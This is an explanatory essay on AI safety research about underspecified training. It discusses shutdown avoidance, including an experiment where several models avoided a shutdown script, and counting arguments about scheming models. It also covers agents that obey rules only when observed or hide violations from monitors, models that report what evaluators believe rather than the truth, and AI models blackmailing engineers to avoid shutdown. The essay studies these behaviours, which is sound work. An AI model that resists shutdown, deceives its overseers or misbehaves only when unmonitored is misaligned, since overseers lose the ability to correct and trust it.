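When the discount factor is high enough, $V$ is greater than 1, so shutdown can be best only if $r_{\text{off}}$ is greater than $r$. If there are $n$ such states, $r_{\text{off}}$ must exceed all $n$ of their rewards. Swapping rewards among shutdown and these states does not affect the fit to the training data, so, leaving ties aside, each of the $n+1$ rewards is the highest in an equal share of the compatible reward functions. Shutdown can therefore be best under at most one in $n+1$ of them. With nine states to return to, staying on is best under at least 90 percent.

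This percentage is a share of reward functions. To turn it into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the learned goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for research on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

They also assume that no reward is negative. Suppose that the robot loses 1 point per step at the station, or 10 in total, and loses 5 points once if it switches off. Switching off is better. After the swap, the robot loses 5 points per step at the station and 1 point if it switches off, so switching off is even better. Negative rewards are common in practice, and Brown and Young used one in their mazes.

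The example also works only if the robot couldn't have driven to the depot during training. If it could have, a reward function that makes the charging station worth 200 points would have made driving there better than sorting parcels, so that reward function wouldn't fit what the robot did.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem implies little about harm, because in this model nobody asks the agent to shut down and nothing bad happens if it stays on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more general point that a tendency to seek power doesn't predict what an agent will do in the many situations where none of its options clearly gives it more power than the others. The paper predicts that the tendency will be more informative if agents get opportunities to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

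### Thorstad's objection to equal probability

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the assumption of equal probability is implausible. He asks the reader to imagine coming across someone's unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, even if they had never been in this situation and even though they could steal the snake or use it to scare children. If every reward function that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, the chance that they would walk away could be no more than one half, and each further option would reduce it.

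The reward functions in the theorem have a separate number for every state, so an agent can't use what it learns in one state to predict the reward in another. People do better because they have learned about theft in general. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn to represent features such as theft, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

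He also notes that if rewards can be any numbers, infinitely many reward functions fit the training, so "equally likely" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to measure sets of them. Krakovna and Kramar do not specify such a measure.

Thorstad's objection shows that agents needn't behave randomly in new situations, but not that they will generalise as their designers want. An agent that has learned about theft may have learned "don't steal" or "don't steal from people who might notice". Even if the parcel robot generalises by features, it may use the wrong one, because "heavy" and "red" are both features. A model can also generalise a bad lesson broadly, as when fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

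Thorstad describes a shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that gives some idea of how much instructions matter. They gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs and went on solving problems. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

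A randomly drawn goal would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. The models had been told to finish the problems, so they may have treated the shutdown script as an obstacle to their task. But Grok 4's results show that plainly asking a model to comply isn't always enough. Thorstad accepts that ordinary training may include too few shutdown requests, and he supports adding more.

### Counting schemers

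The most debated counting argument in AI safety concerns scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the training episode ends, and expect a good score now to help it later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model without a hidden plan needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Its goal might be coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with coins. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would collect the coins to avoid detection. Schemers seem to far outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

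Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He does not endorse it, because it treats training as a random draw from a list of individual models. But he gives some weight to a looser version, and he thinks much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each pair, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

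$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

Networks trained on this task generalise to new sums, although the counting argument implies that they should fail. A function drawn at random from those that fit the training sums would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right, so training can't be anything like such a random draw.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so the limits of their architecture don't explain why networks succeed. They trained networks with an additional reward for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent right on a test where guessing gives 50 percent. An ordinary network in the same experiment got 98.5 percent.

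According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as the table for the parcel robot shows. The principle works for the six faces of a die, but only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners.

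Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals, because they think a goal is usually a convenient description of what a system does. Counting would make sense if a network had a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with anything. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This program has an explicit objective, but even with a huge number of plans to choose from, it would be unlikely to pick a plan like blackmailing the hospital's administration into cancelling all future operations. It would be more likely to pick a plan that exploits the classifier's errors, such as having staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

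They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 percent for a model that pursues goals coherently, knows its situation, and is somewhat more capable than a human, if developers train it with the standard methods of 2023. Carlsmith says his number is intuitive, and neither estimate comes from a calculation.

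### Replies to the parody

In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that we should count settings of a network's weights, not functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, as Mingard and colleagues found in small networks. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will often generalise, so the parody fails. The original argument could still hold if most of the settings that score well produce schemers.

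If this reply is right, the dispute depends on inductive bias more than on the number of possible goals. One commenter used the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60 percent. The same commenter pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels helped a lot, even though countless strange rules also fitted those levels.

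A different reply is that overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. Developers can detect overfitting with held-out tests, and over the years they have kept the architectures and training methods that do well on them. A schemer would also pass these tests, so this process hasn't selected against scheming in the same way. The parody shows that counting possible outcomes can give a badly wrong prediction, but networks' success at addition is only weak evidence about what they do when no test distinguishes the alternatives.

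Carlsmith compares the choice between types of model to Bob's choice of where to eat. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he will probably go to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what he likes, it seems better to assign equal probability to each cuisine than to each restaurant. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to include a very good one.

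Carlsmith's weaker argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument, is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. He wouldn't say the same of a model that performs well only because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one very specific goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. Belrose and Pope reply that it applies equally to overfitting, where the conclusion is false. But it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously until someone had tested for it, and the hazy argument supports only the same caution about scheming.

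Carlsmith also shows how selection could favour non-schemers even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining candidates. A preference for non-schemers would then need to be equivalent to only 100 steps to offset that ratio, while training a very large model may take more than a million.

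However, the steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. A million more parcels from the same belt would do nothing to favour "heavy" over "red". Carlsmith thinks that scheming has a disadvantage in training, because a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out when to behave well. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises schemer-like goals whenever they lead it to give up immediate reward for a later benefit. Whether these pressures are strong enough depends on the details of real training runs.

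### Behaviour that training never scores

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, give an argument that does not depend on counting or hidden goals. They point out that training can respond only to scored behaviour, so a policy that always follows a rule and one that follows it only when it predicts that it will be scored may look the same throughout training.

For example, a company might have an e-mail agent that must never reveal the contents of private messages. The agent complies while the company reviews its e-mails, but once the reviews stop, it forwards a private message to rescue a stalled negotiation.

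Baum and colleagues define an episode's observation status $\omega$ as 1 if the agent's behaviour affects its training, its evaluation or the decision to use it, and 0 otherwise. The policy estimates this status from what it has observed so far, and $\delta$ denotes its estimate. One policy, $\pi_u$, follows the rules in every episode, while the policies in a family $\Pi_c$ follow them only when $\delta$ is high and otherwise pursue their task without regard to the rules.

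Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of behaviour in scored episodes, and let $L$ be any training objective that depends only on that behaviour. The formal observation is that

$$\text{if } \pi_1 \text{ and } \pi_2 \text{ behave identically on } \operatorname{supp}(\mathcal{D}), \text{ then } L(\pi_1) = L(\pi_2),$$

where $\operatorname{supp}(\mathcal{D})$ is the support of $\mathcal{D}$. This follows at once, because $L$ depends on nothing else. So if a policy in $\Pi_c$ follows the rules in all scored episodes, the objective can't distinguish it from $\pi_u$.

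Designers usually fix a gap in the training data by adding the missing cases, as the parcel robot's designers can do with painted parcels. Suppose that the robot also has a sensor that detects whether an inspector is present, and that it earns points only when one is. The designers want to know whether it sorts by weight when nobody is watching. If they hide the inspector and score the robot in secret, that episode is scored too, so no number of such tests can cover an unscored episode. Baum and colleagues use this point to distinguish the problem from ordinary goal misgeneralisation, which more varied training data can fix.

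The observation becomes a safety problem if a deployed agent sometimes acts without being scored and can predict better than chance whether an episode will be scored. Most deployed agents meet the first condition, because scoring everything is expensive. Baum and colleagues add that agents can sometimes influence whether an episode is scored, for instance by choosing a communication channel that nobody logs.

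The second assumption is easier to attack. Suppose a company keeps complete records of an agent's work and chooses episodes to score by lottery at the end of each day. Nothing the agent can observe while working predicts which episodes will be scored, so the scored episodes are a fair sample of all its work. A policy that breaks rules during ordinary work would lose reward whenever the lottery picks one of its violations. Baum and colleagues argue that a policy can learn whatever marks an episode as logged, but in this case there is no such mark. The lottery still fails if the agent can act outside the records or if the scorer doesn't recognise a violation. Scoring may also come too late to prevent serious harm.

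Baum and colleagues argue that giving a model written rules does not avoid the problem, because its response to them is also part of its policy, which developers shaped by scoring the model's behaviour. One policy may treat the rules as binding, while another may have learned that following them brings reward in certain circumstances, but both behave the same way whenever they are scored.

### What indistinguishability does and doesn't imply

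Baum and colleagues conclude that behaviour in scored episodes can't certify that a model will always comply. The observation doesn't show that the model is likely to break rules in secret. Suppose that before any tests, we consider $\pi_u$ nine times as likely as $\Pi_c$, and that both would certainly pass. After the tests, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\pi_u \mid \text{pass})}{P(\Pi_c \mid \text{pass})} = 9 \cdot \frac{1}{1} = 9.$$

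The tests have ruled out policies that break rules openly, but they haven't changed how probable $\Pi_c$ is relative to $\pi_u$. We have to base that ratio on something else, such as knowledge of the pipeline's inductive bias. Baum and colleagues take no side on which is more probable. They note that a bias towards simple policies favours $\pi_u$, which never needs to estimate $\delta$, whereas a bias towards reusing abilities from pretraining favours $\Pi_c$, because pretrained models already adapt their behaviour to context.

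They also write that inductive bias alone determines behaviour outside the scored episodes. This is true in the sense that training doesn't respond to whether unscored behaviour is good. But the same weights usually govern behaviour in both scored and unscored episodes, so training on the scored ones also changes behaviour in the unscored ones. In the example with two weights, training only on ordinary parcels changed the score of the painted one.

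The paper makes the stronger claim that a model trained by reinforcement learning obeys a rule only as long as doing so earns more reward than breaking it. The observation doesn't support this, and some trained agents don't behave that way. The CoinRun agents kept running to the end of the level when that no longer earned any reward, and another agent followed its partner from sphere to sphere even while receiving negative rewards. A model could similarly keep obeying a rule after the rewards that trained it to do so have stopped.

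Baum and colleagues argue that when developers repeatedly look for violations and train against the ones they find, they select for policies that pass detection. But this also selects for policies that always comply. Suppose that out of 100 candidate policies, 50 always comply, 30 break rules openly and 20 break them only in secret. If the developers discard the 30 that they catch, the share that breaks rules in secret rises from 20 to 29 percent, and the share that always complies rises from 50 to 71 percent. Secret violators come to outnumber compliant policies only if training often turns open violators into secret ones.

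Baum and colleagues cite, as evidence that this happens, published experiments in which models complied more when they seemed to expect monitoring, hid violations from a monitor or became better at recognising tests. They recommend presuming that any improvement in compliance reflects better detection of tests until someone rules this out. The case for this presumption depends on how well the experiments represent ordinary training, because the formal observation is equally compatible with the opposite presumption.

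Two policies can behave identically in every scored episode and still have different weights, so evidence from inside a model could show which one it learned. If the weight on the parcel robot's inspector sensor is exactly zero, the designers can tell without running a test that the inspector can't affect how the robot sorts. A large network's policy is harder to read from its weights.

Researchers train probes, small programs meant to detect a property such as test awareness from a network's internal activity. Baum and colleagues warn that a probe checked only against observed behaviour can miss whatever behavioural tests miss. If developers then train the model to satisfy the probe, the probe becomes one more test for the model to pass. Researchers can also check probes on models deliberately trained to comply only under observation. This avoids that problem, but a probe that works on these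 models may not work on a model that learned to hide its behaviour differently. These are reasons for caution about current methods, but they don't show that the formal observation also applies to evidence from a model's internals.

### Truthful answers and answers that people accept

Developers face a related problem when a model knows more than they do. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether programs are correct, and every label the engineer gives in training is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that at least two policies are then optimal. One reports whether the program is correct, and the other reports whether the engineer would think it is correct. They differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the engineer most needs help.

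The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give what the agent itself considers most probable. An agent with bad information can be honest and wrong. If $Y$ is the unknown fact, an answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y},$$

where $P_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers coincide, so rewarding correct answers seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

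The paper proves two results about when this fails. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always approves programs with a certain kind of error, and 3 percent of the training programs contain it. A truthful model matches the engineer's labels 97 percent of the time, while a model that predicts the engineer's opinion matches all of them. The second model gets more reward, so every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. This is a structural failure, since the specification favours one policy over the other.

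The second result, on underspecification, covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that are fully capable in training over the others, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, and it doesn't apply to a pipeline whose inductive bias reliably favours honest agents. Like the argument from Baum and colleagues, it rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone.

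However, developers can sometimes get the missing evidence. They can reward a model for answers they can check only later or with better instruments, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet in 1846. They could also plant flaws in programs, so that they know the right label even when an engineer reading the code would miss the flaw. These labels separate the truth from the engineer's opinion but not from the opinion of the people who planted the flaws, which a model could learn to predict instead.

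## Ways to narrow the set of possible policies

The parcel robot's designers can create the missing training cases, in which weight and colour indicate different bins, much as developers plant flaws in programs.

### Adding the missing cases

Suppose the designers add two parcels to the training data, both with the lamp off: a light red one that belongs in bin B and a heavy one without red paint that belongs in bin A. Each parcel halves the number of policies that earn full reward, so 16 become 4. All four sort by weight while the lamp is off, but they differ on the same two parcels when the lamp is on:

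| Remaining rule for bin A | Light, red, lamp on | Heavy, not red, lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | B | A |
| "Reavy": heavy with the lamp off, red with it on | A | B |
| Heavy, or red with the lamp on | A | A |
| Heavy, but also red if the lamp is on | B | B |

The designers can't distinguish these four policies using the original parcels, because weight and colour agreed on every parcel. To exclude the last three policies, they need to repeat both new examples with the lamp on.

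An inductive bias can make this unnecessary. "Heavy" needs one feature and the other three policies each need all three features, so a preference for fewer features now selects "heavy". Before, that preference couldn't rule out "red". In the model with whole-number weights from −2 to 2, the two parcels reduce the 19 fitting settings to four, all of which give "heavy".

Without a helpful bias, the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of irrelevant inputs. If the robot had ten irrelevant yes/no sensors instead of the lamp, the designers would need an example of each parcel with each of the 2¹⁰ combinations of sensor readings, or 2,048 examples in total.

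A few added cases may also have little effect in a large data set, because they hardly change the average loss. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used bird photographs in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Adding 128 photographs with the opposite backgrounds to ordinary training worked less well than a different method, described in the section on disagreement below, that needed only four labelled photographs.

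Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret instead of the average loss. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return and its own. If an agent loses 1 point in one level in 1,000 because it learned the wrong goal, its average regret is 0.001 but its largest regret is 1, so a program that searches for high regret will concentrate on those rare levels. The designers don't have to know in advance which levels those are or which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they must be able to train the agent in the levels the program finds. The reward must also be correct there, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong in such unusual cases.

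### Three kinds of stress test

Designers can also look for unwanted policies after training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds of stress test. A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups and scores the policy on each group separately. A shifted test scores the policy on data from a different distribution. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

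The table applies one test of each kind to the four original policies that ignore the lamp.

| Test | "Heavy" | "Red" | "Heavy and red" | "Heavy or red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified: ordinary parcels, scored separately for lamp on and off | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Shifted: all four combinations of weight and colour equally common | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Contrastive: paint a light parcel red; the bin should stay the same | passes | fails | passes | fails |

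The stratified test excludes no policies here because it uses parcels from the same belt. It helps when a good average hides poor results on a small group. For example, a robot that missorts every fragile parcel can still sort 98 percent of parcels correctly if only 2 percent are fragile.

The shifted test gives "heavy and red" and "heavy or red" the same score, although they make opposite mistakes. The contrastive test separates them, and the designers can use it without knowing the right bin, as long as they know that paint shouldn't matter. But "heavy and red" passes because it sends light parcels to bin B whatever their colour. To detect its mistake, the designers would also have to cover the red paint on a heavy parcel.

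D'Amour and colleagues used altered inputs to test a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring. A model can therefore learn from the timing and choice of tests as well as from their results. Testing habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relies on them may do badly at another hospital.

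The researchers trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three architectures, and all performed about equally well on held-out records. They then moved the test patients' records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly at different points in the patients' records.

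### When a test becomes part of the specification

Suppose the designers train many robots and keep one that puts a light red parcel in bin B with the lamp off. Eight of the 16 policies pass this test, the same eight that would remain if the parcel had been in the training data. By selecting on the test, the designers have added it to the specification. Passing it is no longer independent evidence that the chosen robot sorts by weight, because they would have discarded any robot that failed. They need a different test to get independent evidence, and among D'Amour's language models, success on one stress test was often a poor predictor of success on another.

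Selection also requires a pipeline that sometimes produces a suitable policy. If one run in ten passes, the designers need 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one suitable policy. If every run leads to "red", more runs won't help.

Training directly on a test can have a similarly narrow effect. In a test using fictional scenarios, earlier AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's summary of its work on this behaviour, reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail significantly but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment. The added examples excluded policies that blackmail people in that kind of scenario, but apparently not policies that misbehave in other ways.

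### Training models to disagree

Repeated training with different seeds may miss policies that the pipeline rarely produces. Researchers can instead train several models together and reward them for fitting the training data while disagreeing on other inputs. They can then label an input on which the models disagree and keep the model that matches the label.

For the parcel robot, this method needs some parcels with new combinations of features, but they don't need labels at first. Suppose the method produces one robot that sorts by weight and another that sorts by colour. A person says where a red parcel that isn't heavy belongs, and the designers keep the robot that puts the parcel there.

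Lee and colleagues do this with a single network that has several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, the heads must make their predictions as independent of one another as possible. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(f,g) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs to which head $f$ gives label $a$ and head $g$ gives label $b$. It is zero if the label from one head gives no information about the label from the other. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite label would rely on the same features.

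If all eight kinds of parcel are equally common in the unlabelled data, "heavy" and "red" have a mutual information of zero. "Heavy and red" and "heavy or red" have about 0.085, so the method ranks the first pair higher. But "reavy" and "hed", which use weight and colour in opposite lamp conditions, also have a mutual information of zero. If training produces this pair, the right policy is not among the candidates, and a label for a light red parcel with the lamp off selects "reavy", which still missorts parcels when the lamp is on.

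In the experiment with bird photographs, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst. Their method reached 82.4 percent with two heads, while an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8 percent. Both models in the ensemble tended to learn the background, so choosing between them helped little. Each training step of the new method took about twice the usual computation, and the method also needed unlabelled photographs from the new setting and, in most experiments, 16 labels. The results were weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. When the researchers tuned each method using group labels, worst-group accuracy was 55 percent for the new method and 81.1 percent for the best alternative. Without group labels for tuning, the new method stayed at 55 percent and the alternatives fell to 40.6 percent or less.

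A model's input gradient shows which small changes to a picture would most affect its score. Teney and colleagues train models to have input gradients at right angles to one another, so that they respond to different changes. Models can meet this requirement by each relying on a few isolated pixels, so the researchers also require the gradients to match the ways real pictures vary.

Researchers tested training several models to differ from one another, using pictures made of four tiles, any of which was enough to predict the training label. An ordinary network used only the easiest tile, a handwritten digit. When the researchers made each tile in turn the only informative one, its accuracy averaged 62.5 percent. Among eight models trained to differ, the best one for each tile averaged 84.8 percent after further tuning, close to the 85.5 percent from training on the right tile directly. The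 84.8 percent average assumes that somebody always picks the best model. In a second experiment, with images of tissue from different hospitals, the best model for one group of hospitals was typically not the best for another. Having people label about 1 percent of the images from the new hospital, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose well.

The choice of unlabelled data matters too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared Lee's method with D-BAT, which trains models to disagree on every unlabelled input. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature always pointed to the wrong label in the unlabelled data, and Lee's method worked best when it did so half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data moved away from a method's best case.

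If every unlabelled parcel is either light and red or heavy and not red, the policies "heavy" and "red" disagree on all of them, so D-BAT favours this pair. Lee's method avoids the pair because each policy's choice perfectly predicts the other's, which makes their mutual information about 0.69, the highest possible value with two bins.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best architecture or pretraining method instead of the best could reduce accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two models didn't meaningfully improve results. Rewarding disagreement therefore doesn't replace inductive bias, which still influences which of the many possible disagreements the models learn.

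Designers can also run two models and refer a case to a person whenever the models disagree. Suppose one robot follows "heavy" and another follows "red". If 5 percent of parcels are light and red and the rest are of the familiar kinds, the robots will refer that 5 percent to a person. If both robots have learned "red", they will refer none and make the same mistake. Several reward models shared a mistake in this way when they favoured lists.

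### Constraints inside and outside the policy

If the designers disconnect the colour sensor, the robot can distinguish only four situations: heavy or light, with the lamp on or off. All four occur in training, so "heavy" is the only policy that fits the training data. Disconnecting the lamp sensor instead leaves four policies, because the robot can still sort by weight, by colour or by both.

This builds an invariance into the policy, so a certain change to the input can't affect the output. The designers need to know which change is irrelevant, and the robot can't respond to that change even if it later matters, for example if the depot starts marking dangerous goods in red. With photographs, there may be no single input to disconnect. Limiting how fast a network's scores change as its input changes, as in certified robustness, excludes policies that react strongly to tiny changes but allows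 policies that sort by colour.

D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney model's inputs, and it did as well on held-out records as before. They describe this result as preliminary, and removing the time stamps doesn't rule out every unwanted policy, since a model could still use the pattern of blood tests that staff ordered. But the result fits their argument that a constraint need not reduce ordinary accuracy when the problem is underspecification, because a policy that satisfies the constraint already fits the data equally well. The argument doesn't apply to structural failures, such as the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink marks.

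A rule can also act outside the learned policy. Suppose the designers install a gate that weighs each parcel on its way to bin A and redirects light ones to bin B. The robot can still have any of the 16 policies, but the gate corrects every mistake with a light red parcel. It doesn't correct the robot when it wrongly puts a heavy parcel in bin B, so four patterns of behaviour remain for the robot and gate together.

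Using the gate during training can leave the robot's own policy less constrained. When the reward depends on where a parcel ends up, the robot gets its point for every light parcel whichever bin it chooses. Training then fixes its choice only for heavy red parcels, with the lamp on and with it off, so 2⁶ = 64 policies fit instead of 16. If the gate later breaks, the robot may missort ordinary light parcels that it would have sorted correctly if trained without the gate.

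### Written specifications and their gaps

Nobody can build a test for every requirement that a company has for a language model, such as being honest or respecting a user's choices. Companies therefore write documents of principles and use them in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's announcement, reposted by skybrian-links as *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including relevant conversations, replies that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible replies.

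A short text can exclude many policies. "Sort by weight alone" leaves only one of the robot's 16. Wagner and colleagues argue that ordinary language is efficient when many results are acceptable, and that formal languages such as program code are better when the requirements are very specific. They prove a lower limit on the average length of a description in ordinary language,

$$L_{\text{NL}}(\sigma) \ge \sigma + \Delta,$$

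where $\sigma$ is the amount of information that the description must convey about the wanted result and $\Delta$ is the extra cost of using a language that has to cover every subject. A formal description has a roughly fixed length, because it always gives every detail. Beyond some level of detail, it is therefore the shorter of the two, unless the formal language is very wordy.

Principles in ordinary language can also conflict or fail to cover a case. Suppose the robot's manual contains two rules, "Heavy parcels go in bin A" and "Fragile parcels go in bin B". The rules conflict for a heavy, fragile parcel, and neither covers a light parcel that isn't fragile.

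Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such problems by comparing answers from different models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The collection contained over 410,000 requests, including variants in which the user clearly favoured one of the values.

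Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how far each answer favoured each of two values, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. The measure of disagreement is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the 12 models. The threshold for high disagreement is 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 6 and six score 3. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial differences across most of the models.

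Companies have different specifications, so some of this is expected. Comparing five OpenAI models is a better test of a single document, because OpenAI trained them all to follow its published Model Spec. Three language models rated whether each answer complied, and the table counts an answer as a failure if the majority rated it a violation or unclear.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among the five |
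|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When the researchers read examples where all five failed, they found conflicts within the document. Under one principle, the model should assume that users have good intentions, while other principles restrict dangerous information. For some requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, answering violates the restrictions and refusing violates the assumption of good intentions.

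The specification excluded dangerous answers but did not define how helpful a refusal should be. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe while others only refused, and the judges passed all the answers.

Models can agree even when their specification is unclear. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals a violation of the principle that a model should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, though they note that refusing fits the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. The models resolved this conflict in the same way, so a search for disagreement would have missed it.

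Disagreement doesn't always come from the document. The five models differ in size and training, and a model can break a clear rule because training failed to teach it. The judges were also unreliable. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, and another rejected it because it left out well-established science. If developers use such judges to score answers in training, the reward for an answer can depend on the judge even when the document is the same.

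### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

A stated reason can cover cases that examples leave out. Amin and colleagues describe a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn to avoid laptops, although the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. If that purpose were written down for the robot, it could also keep a glass of water away from a phone.

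Anthropic gives a similar argument for explaining its intentions in the constitution, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that the most effective training taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably also helped, even though they did not resemble the tests.

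Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate in one test fell from 22 to 15 percent after training on good responses, and to 3 percent when the responses included ethical reasoning. Training on a separate set of conversations, in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times as large that imitated the test. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026), which covers the same work, reports that training on constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

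These results suggest that training on reasons excludes some policies that training on demonstrations allows, such as one that behaves well only in scenarios resembling the demonstrations. But a model can learn to write ethical reasoning that doesn't determine how it acts in other situations. Some blackmail remained even in these tests, so the training didn't exclude every unwanted policy.

### How a model learns to read the text

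A written instruction is also an input, and training determines how a policy responds to it. Suppose the parcel robot has a fourth sensor that registers which of two instructions is on a screen. The screen shows the same text throughout training, and the designers switch to "Sort by weight alone" when the first painted parcels arrive. The robot can now face 16 situations, and training covers only four of them, so 2¹² = 4,096 policies fit the data. Some of these policies follow the new instruction, and others ignore it or do the opposite. The text narrows the robot's behaviour only if the robot has learned, somewhere in the pipeline, what such texts mean.

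Language models learn much of how to interpret instructions and principles in pretraining, but not always as developers intend. In the experiments on inoculation prompting, telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could make it adopt one. Two models may also agree on every training example that mentions honesty and still apply the principle differently in other situations.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) examines this problem for labels that describe how developers evaluate a model's answers. The aim is for a model trained under weaker evaluation to behave well when a label describes stronger evaluation. The paper argues that developers can describe their feedback method more accurately than they can make the feedback reflect what they want. For example, the robot's designers can truthfully write "scored by a camera that cannot weigh parcels", even if the camera's scores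 are often wrong.

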